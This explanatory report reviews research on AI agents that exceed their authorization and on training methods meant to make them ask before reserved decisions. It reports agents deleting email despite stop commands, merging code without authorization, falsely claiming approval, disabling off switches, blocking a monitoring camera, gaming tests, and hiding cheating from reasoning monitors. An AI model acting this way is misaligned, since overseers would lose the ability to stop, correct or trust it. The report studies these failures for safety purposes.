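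The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3. The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high reasoning effort (19.1 percent).

Agents overstepped about as often when they completed the task (19.1 percent of runs) as when they didn't (about a fifth). GLM 5.3 completed about 95 percent of its tasks but had the highest rates of overstepping in the runs it completed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales target in its own workspace. It searched the user's home directory instead, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

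### Stakes and pressure

Zhang and colleagues used 91 pairs of tasks to test whether agents overstep less when doing so could hurt someone. In one version of each pair, the unauthorized action would directly cause harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach, and in the other it wouldn't. Agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs with direct harm and 20.8 percent of runs without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash did overstep significantly less when harm was possible. If the other models took more care over harmful actions, the effect was small.

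Another 87 pairs compared ordinary pressures with malicious text that an outsider had planted to make the agent overstep. The ordinary pressures had more effect than the planted text (23.5 percent compared with 17.6 percent). They included vague requests, old instructions that no longer applied, and approved procedures that took more steps than an available shortcut. An accounts agent would face the last of these whenever waiting for the manager took longer than paying.

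### Agents that asked first

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 8.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6 percent. Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user first, compared with 21.6 percent of the runs in which they did not. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work.

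This is a correlation, so asking may not have caused the difference. Agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice, and they would overstep less on those tasks even without asking. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the result as causal because real users may be unavailable, tired of confirming things, or swayed by how an agent words its request.

Even if asking caused the whole difference, making agents ask in every run would lower the overall rate only from 19.2 to 14.0 percent. The simulated user was scripted to refuse any unauthorized action the agent proposed, so agents that asked and still overstepped had presumably asked about something else or ignored the answer. An accounts agent could likewise ask the manager which date to put on a payment and then approve the payment without asking.

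### Spelling out the limits

Telling an agent exactly what it may do seems to help keep it within those limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents innocent requests that they could complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of a live system's login credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products in this example deleted the credentials.

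The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models and measured how often the agent overstepped:

| Model running in Claude Code | With the statement | Without the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

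Qu and colleagues conclude that a test can miss the problem if it states the limits, because the agent then only has to check its actions against them. A real user who writes "tidy up this folder" leaves the agent to work out the limits.

The effect is probably smaller in more varied tasks. The researchers chose these 76 scenarios by hand. In a larger set, where they also randomized four other features, such as the style of the request and the number of distractions, the effect of removing the statement for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The results also weren't very stable, since a repeat of the MiniMax test without the statement gave a rate of 6.6 percent instead of 21.1.

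### Why these are not everyday rates

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu et al., 2026) found that agents overstepped in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs, an overall rate similar to AuthorizationBench's. The study combined four programming harnesses with five models and ran each of the 20 pairs 500 times. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 4.8 to 57.2 percent.

AuthorizationBench was developed from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so its one-in-five rate of overstepping probably overstates how often agents do so in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues come close to applying that rate to all tasks when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorized in one of them.

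SNARE selects even more strongly for overstepping. It builds an opportunity to overstep into every scenario, discards scenarios that wouldn't separate a cautious agent from an overeager one, and then adds one or two nudges toward overstepping. Each pair of harness and model gets 500 runs. SNARE uses 360 of them to try 15 scenarios of each of 24 kinds, and steers the other 140 toward the kinds that have produced the most overstepping so far. Qu and colleagues call the result an "elicitation rate" and say it isn't a measure of prevalence.

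To get from such a rate to an everyday one, we would need to know how often ordinary tasks contain a similar temptation. If a share $t$ of tasks do, and the agent oversteps in a fraction $r$ of those and never in the others, then

$$\text{everyday rate} = t \times r$$

The benchmarks don't measure $t$, the share of tasks that contain a temptation. With $r$ at 20 percent, the everyday rate would be 0.4 percent if one task in 50 contained a temptation and 10 percent if half of them did. Even at the lower rate, an agent that handled 1,000 invoices a week would make about four unauthorized decisions a week.

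The rates also depend on what researchers count as overstepping. *SNARE* counts a run if the agent leaves behind or deletes any file without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. This may help explain why the two programming studies disagree. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 percent in OpenHands, a harness that tends to ask before continuing. In *SNARE*, the same model overstepped in 19.6 percent of runs in Claude Code and 42.8 percent in OpenHands. A company couldn't safely choose between the two products based on either study. Comparisons within one study, such as the same task with and without stated limits, are more informative than the overall rates.

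### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta. Yue had explicitly reserved that decision, asking the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to." The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the chat.

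In Yue's real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without approval. One command, labeled "nuclear option," was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. Yue asked what it was doing and, over the next three minutes, told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands. Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

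Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks condenses the earlier part of a conversation that gets too long. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait. An agent can't follow an instruction it no longer has, whatever its training rewarded, so the incident is weak evidence that training teaches agents to bypass people. It looks more like an accidental version of the experiment in which Qu and colleagues removed the statement of consent.

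The lost instruction doesn't fully explain what happened, because the agent continued even after Yue told it to stop. Perhaps the software didn't pass on her new messages in time, but this is unclear from her posts. Even without an instruction to check, an agent could have done so before a mass deletion. Another user suggested that OpenClaw might have had other instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had searched for such instructions beforehand and removed all the ones she found, but may have missed one.

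Yue's safeguard existed only as a sentence in the conversation. If the email account itself had required approval for deletions, compaction couldn't have removed that requirement.

### Oversteps in real programming work

Forgetting earlier instructions seems to cause only a small share of the problems developers have with coding agents in everyday programming. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it did. In 4.3 percent of these, the agent had failed to carry earlier context forward. In 36.5 percent, it had clearly received an instruction and didn't follow it. The labels for causes are approximate, since they matched those of human experts in 72 percent of a sample.

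Agents violated an explicit constraint in 38 percent of the episodes and went beyond the request in 10 percent. For example, some treated a question about the code as permission to change it. But many of the violated constraints had nothing to do with reserved decisions. Some were about how to write the code, and in some episodes an agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to.

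In about 90 percent of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 11 of them, about one in every 1,900 sessions, the agent caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved crossing an explicit limit on the agent's authority, such as publishing a release without confirmation. In another, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't yet saved to it. Serious damage was rare, but it usually came from the kind of decision people most want to keep. The count is rough because the severity labels matched the experts' in only 64 percent of a sample.

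Tang and colleagues could find only problems that developers noticed and mentioned in the chat. If an agent made a decision that the developer never discovered, the session would look normal.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* partly fills the gap by examining what agents did whether or not the developer objected. It searches 8,600 real sessions for agents evading checks on their work or exaggerating their success. Severe cases of each behavior appeared in around 2 percent of sessions. In some, an agent merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work. Because the sessions come from real use, the figures avoid the problem of agents behaving differently when they recognize a test.

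Public programming sessions don't cover everything agents do. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents coordinated with one another, and none alerted a human.

Tang and colleagues also found that problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of problems that involved violated constraints rose. They suggest that training may favor correct code because following a developer's rules is harder to measure. That explanation fits the argument about outcome rewards, but the rising share doesn't establish it. The share would also rise if agents made fewer programming errors and violated constraints as often as before.

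### How often agents stop to ask

In everyday programming, agents seldom stop to ask a question. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, where a turn is the agent's work on one user message. This rate hardly varied with how much of the final code the agent wrote. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns and objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46 percent of their messages.

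A rate of 3 percent isn't necessarily too low. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and many turns probably gave the agent nothing to ask about. We also can't compare the rate directly with the 31.8 percent in AuthorizationBench, which counts whole tasks rather than turns. If each turn had an independent 3 percent chance of containing a question, a session of five turns would contain at least one question about 14 percent of the time. The many corrections suggest that more questions would sometimes have helped, although some corrections were reports of bugs that no question would have prevented.

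In Anthropic's own data, by contrast, Claude Code stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that agents stopped so much less often in their data than in Anthropic's. Developers who publish their sessions may work differently from other users, which could explain some of the difference.

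People who come to trust an agent may also rely on it more to raise problems. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less reason to step in.

The data on complex tasks are encouraging because they suggest that agents can adjust how often they ask. But the data measure difficulty, and a difficult task isn't always a high-stakes one. Writing a compiler is hard, but the user can throw away a bad one, whereas paying a $400,000 invoice may take a single command. An agent that asked only when its task was difficult would pay the invoice without asking.

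## Can training be changed so that agents ask when it matters?

Developers can reward an agent during training for consulting people about important decisions. They can also change how a training method assigns credit, so that an agent gains nothing by avoiding people. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on small models or in simple artificial worlds. Several of the methods worked well there, but some need a person to identify the important decisions beforehand.

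### Putting a price on errors

Mohamadi and colleagues, whose penalty for wrong answers came up earlier, call their method Reinforced Hesitation. The confidence threshold follows from its scores, which are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times \lambda = p(1 + \lambda) - \lambda$$

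Abstaining earns 0, so it is the better choice when

$$p(1 + \lambda) < \lambda \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

To make the accounts agent stop unless it was 99 percent sure of a payment, a developer would set the penalty at 99.

The threshold for acting alone is higher if the agent can ask someone. Suppose asking always leads to a success but lowers the score from 1 to $1 - c$. Acting alone is then better only when $p$ is above $1 - c/(1 + \lambda)$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 9$ and a deduction of $c = 0.1$ for asking, the agent should stop below 90 percent confidence if nobody is available, but ask below 99 percent if the finance manager is.

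Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems. Without a penalty, it got 11.4 percent of them wrong and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25 percent, and the model still solved 87.6 percent of the problems. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75 percent, but the model said "I don't know" to about 34 percent of the problems and solved only about 63 percent. With the smaller penalty, the model lost roughly one correct answer for every five errors it avoided. When the penalty was raised to 10, it lost about seven correct answers for each further error avoided, which would make sense for large bank transfers but not for homework.

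Training can also seem to be failing partway through. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle-solving model was abstaining on 97 percent of the easy puzzles after about 80 steps, and a developer who stopped then would have had a useless model. By step 300, it abstained on only 10 percent of the easy puzzles, while still abstaining on more than 95 percent of the hard ones.

A company would probably like a single agent that takes more care when told that more is at stake. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstention by only 8 percentage points, whereas models trained separately on those two penalties differed by 34 points. The single model seems to have learned a compromise for the average penalty. On this evidence, a company would do better to use separately trained agents for small and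 large payments than to rely on a warning in the instructions.

An abstention also protects a decision only if the declined decision then goes to a person. To get more answers, Mohamadi and colleagues pass a declined problem to a less cautious model or ask the same model again. With up to 64 tries per puzzle, a model trained with a penalty of 1 raised its success rate from 77.5 to 92.5 percent. Its abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent, but its wrong answers rose from about 3 to 7 percent. Retrying is a sensible way to solve puzzles, but in the accounts department it would mean that the software asked the agent to reconsider each time it declined to pay the invoice, until it paid, without consulting a person.

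For reserved decisions, the reward has to fall whenever the agent acts without approval, even if the manager would have approved the payment. A penalty for errors wouldn't do this, because such a payment isn't an error. In the earlier example where the agent needed only permission, it earned 0.80 by paying at once and 0.72 by asking. If the checker always noticed a missing approval, any penalty above 0.08 would make asking the better choice. If the checker noticed one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8. A missing approval is much easier to detect than fraud because it is visible as soon as the episode ends. The developer still needs to know which decisions the company has reserved.

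A penalty that works at first may also need adjusting later. Agarwal and colleagues kept changing the rewards because, in their model, fixed rewards generally can't keep an agent behaving well while its auditor rarely checks. The gains partly carried over to a separate set of programming problems, where agents hallucinated 32 percent less than those trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward.

### Paying for good questions

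A penalty for errors can teach an agent to stop without teaching it what to ask. Liang and colleagues address this by giving their model most of its reward for correctly identifying what is missing from an unsolvable problem. A second small model compares its explanation with a reference. They chose a strict model to make it harder to earn the reward with a poor explanation. About 30 percent of the problems in this stage of training were unsolvable. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model handled unsolvable problems much better than before, about as well as some far larger models, and remained good at solvable ones.

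Acikgoz and colleagues reward the question itself, regardless of whether the task eventually succeeds. In their method, SpeakRL, a model reasons privately and then writes its question between special markers. Part of the reward depends on the format. The rest comes from a language model that judges, for example, whether the question is clear, specific and aimed at the missing information.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations in which a simulated user wanted to make bookings. Training raised its success rate from 25.6 to 46.2 percent. It also shortened the average conversation from 8.1 to 5.8 turns, because one good early question avoided several later exchanges. This weakens the argument that asking must lengthen a conversation, at least when the agent lacks information it will need anyway.

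Reinforcement learning may not have been essential. A simpler method, which learns from pairs of conversations with and without a clarifying question, reached 45.7 percent, and its difference from reinforcement learning is well within the noise. Training the model to imitate good conversations reached only 28.8 percent. The improvement seems to have come from training on the contrast between asking and not asking.

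SpeakRL's reward does not penalize unnecessary questions, and a response without a question can earn only part of the format reward. The training conversations were all meant to contain ambiguities, so asking was usually right. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that in other settings, an agent might learn to ask long or repetitive questions. Developers might then train the habit away, as Reflection did when it penalized Beam's unnecessary follow-up questions. The researchers used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, both to judge questions and to play the user. They also drew their training and test conversations from the same part of a dataset. The agent may do less well with people who communicate differently from the simulated user.

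A reward for informative questions could also fail to encourage requests for permission. "Has this supplier changed banks?" is specific and fills a gap in what the agent knows. If the agent already has all the facts, "May I pay this?" might score poorly with such a judge, even though the company's rule requires the agent to ask it.

### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, train an agent to choose between asking and acting. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks, and the human simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it:

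| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | The planned action goes ahead | The planned action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The planned action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati let the human intervene only if the agent asks, so that they could study what makes an agent accept oversight when nobody can force it to.

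In their main version, both players receive the same reward at each step:

$$R = -\lambda \,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}} \,[\text{agent asks}] - c_{\text{over}} \,[\text{human oversees}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because the agent and the human share every loss, the agent can't gain by acting alone in a way that harms the human. This guarantee holds only if the penalty $\lambda$ includes everything the human stands to lose.

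The penalty also has to be large enough. Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint behavior is completely safe if

$$\lambda > \frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1 - \gamma)\,\eta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\eta$ is the lowest probability of a violation under any unsafe way of playing. If both costs are 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\eta$ is 5 percent, a penalty above 400 is enough. If $\eta$ is 0.5 percent, the figure rises to 4,000. A smaller penalty might still work, but the proof wouldn't cover it. Rare harms are again the difficult ones.

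In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a goal in a small grid, then added lava to its usual route. The human could recognize immediate danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. The pair still learned to avoid the lava and reach the goal, with the agent asking the human at about 28 percent of steps. Similarly, a finance manager could prevent a bad payment without understanding the rest of the agent's work.

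In the main experiment, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios involving software tools. In one, a user asks the agent to unlock a smart lock for everyone invited to a party, but doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. The score drops by 3 points each time the agent asks and each time the human oversees, and by 40 if the agent gives access to the wrong people or for too long. An agent that never asks scores −32 on average. If it asks at every step and the human always oversees, the average is about −18. If it asks only at the two risky steps, the average is positive.

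Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model learned to play the agent and the human. Across ten training runs, the agent asked in at least 97.9 percent of the risky states and in 0 to 19.3 percent of the safe ones. The 30 test scenarios were kept out of training, so the agent hadn't simply memorized where to ask.

However, the risks were specified in advance by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which marked the risky states in each scenario and set the probability and severity of harm. The agent didn't see these labels, but it was instructed to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action might be risky or irreversible. The descriptions of risky states could also hint at the problem. The one about the lock mentioned that the user had given no end time, a kind of hint an agent wouldn't get from an invoice with a new bank account.

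The untrained agent already asked in about 85 percent of the risky states and 40 to 50 percent of the safe ones, so training mainly removed needless questions. That is still useful, because an overseer who gets fewer requests is less likely to tire of them. But a model played the human overseer, and by the end it was overseeing nearly every risky state, which is far more attentive than the testers in Anthropic's study of approvals.

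In the lava world, Overman and Bayati set the penalty for overseeing at ten times the penalty for asking. The agent then asked at about 40 percent of steps, but the human oversaw at only about 32 percent, letting some requests through without looking. Nothing went wrong there, because the agent and the human had learned together which requests mattered. A manager who had never trained with the agent might ignore the wrong requests.

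### Learning to ignore interruptions

An agent that asks at the right moments must also accept being stopped at other times. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, which gives it a reward of 0. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the outdoor job is more important and its owners only meant to protect it from rain.

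Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions then depends on how its training method values the future. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action from the reward $r$ it brings and the value $Q$ of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

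Here $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is an action available there. Q-learning disregards interruptions, so rain doesn't lower the value of going outside. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, including a forced shutdown, so the robot learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. They prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa both eventually learn to act as if no further interruptions will come, provided that interruptions leave the robot enough opportunity to explore.

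*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to other changes in an agent's actions and tested four methods. In one small world, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky, which brought a small reward but made its later moves unreliable.

| Training method | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
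|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Modified Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variants of an agent and favor those with the highest total reward. The agents that left the switch alone were trained with methods that ignore anything that changes the agent's actions, and for the same reason they failed to avoid harming themselves. An accounts agent trained with such a method would accept the manager's interruptions, but might also fail to plan for its own errors.

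In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it act, and aborted the real task if the agent cheated in the simulation. Evolution strategies produced an agent that earned the most reward by behaving well in the simulation and cheating in reality. Q-learning produced one that tried to cheat in both, and the supervisor consistently caught it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable despite its low score, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

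These results apply only indirectly to language-model agents. Developers generally train those with policy-gradient methods, including ones that compare groups of attempts. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification can sometimes fix them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods that search directly for better behavior can be fixed easily. Langlois and Everitt show that modified Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it learns from the agent's own current behavior. This disproves the usual explanation, that learning this way teaches an agent to avoid interruptions. The outcome depends instead on the goal that the method optimizes, so a suitable method for language models may be possible.

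Orseau and Armstrong warn that the seemingly easy solution of leaving interrupted attempts out of training is likely to introduce its own bias. If a developer threw out every attempt that the manager stopped, the accounts agent would learn only from the payments that got through and would never lose reward for the bad ones the manager caught.

### Making an agent indifferent to when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training an agent to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, while still preferring to do its job well within a run of any given length. The agent would then have no reason to spend effort on delaying a shutdown.

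Carey found that one kind of indifference to shutdown failed as soon as avoiding the button brought a trivial gain. Thornley's design is meant to withstand such gains. Someone with no preference between two very different careers usually won't come to prefer one because it pays slightly more. Similarly, a small gain from running longer shouldn't lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents collected coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. An agent's reward depended on the share of coins it collected out of those available for the run length it chose, and shrank when it chose the same length repeatedly. In a simplified version where each repeat earns 90 percent as much, two perfect long runs earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while one perfect long run and one perfect short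 run earn 2, even if far fewer coins are available in the short run. The best strategy is to vary the length and collect as many coins as possible each time, and the agents learned to do roughly that.

An agent in a tiny grid has few ways to interfere with people, so a language model trained the same way might still resist in ways the researchers didn't test. The proposal covers shutdown better than approval. The accounts agent could have no preference about when it is switched off and still prefer a working day when the manager doesn't block its payments to an equally long one when the manager does. It would have no reason to disable the off switch but could still split the invoice into nine small payments.

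### Rewarding one step at a time

Long tasks give an agent time to benefit from getting around people early on. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to remove this benefit in *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

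$$\text{ordinary credit: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + \text{approval}_t$$

The overseer judges in advance whether a step is a sensible part of the task, so the agent can still learn plans that take many steps. But training can't reinforce a plan for a later payoff that the overseer didn't foresee or approve.

In one experiment with MONA, an agent in a small simulated world was supposed to push a single box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the task after the first box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in more. With MONA, blocking the camera brought no reward from the later boxes, and the agent did the task as intended. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA largely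 prevented this.

In the earlier example with 20 invoices, the accounts agent used five turns to switch off the approval screen and saved 20. Ordinary training would count the net gain of 15 turns, while MONA would count only the five turns lost and any approval from the overseer. The overseer should give no approval for switching off a safeguard.

But MONA removes the delayed benefits of good behavior too. Asking the manager about a bank account uses a turn now and helps only later, so the agent will learn to ask only if the overseer's approval outweighs the lost turn. An agent might also miss a good plan because the overseer can't see its value. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before approving, later results again affect how much credit the action gets. MONA also can't prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step, and paying the invoice without permission may be an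 example.

### Teaching the reasons

All these methods shape behavior in situations that resemble the training tasks. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether explaining the reasons for good behavior would improve behavior in a wider range of situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), they trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' rate of misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is a rather different task. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

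Training on examples similar to the test worked less well, because it improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits. A developer who trained an agent on hundreds of fake invoices with changed bank accounts might therefore get one that always asks about bank accounts but still deletes a customer's records without permission. An agent that had learned why some decisions belong to other people might be more likely to ask before deleting the records.

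Kutasov and colleagues had these successes using particular kinds of material and older models. Fictional dilemmas also differ from office work, where ethical choices aren't labeled as such. A developer therefore shouldn't trust an agent trained this way until it has passed tests quite unlike its training.

### When a correction hides the problem

Penalizing a model for a fault may teach it to conceal the fault. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to find out what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the first model's reasoning, and training lowered the reward when that reasoning revealed cheating.

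Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning but still cheated often. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure directly on models' written reasoning.

Suppose the accounts agent wrote, "The manager is slow to reply, so I'll pay now." Penalizing that sentence would teach the agent to omit it, and the developer would lose the clearest warning that the agent was skipping approvals. Penalizing the unapproved payment is safer, but the checker needs a record of the manager's decision from a system that the agent can't edit. In the coding sessions that Transluce examined, some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. If a checker accepted such claims, penalizing missing approvals would teach agents to invent them.
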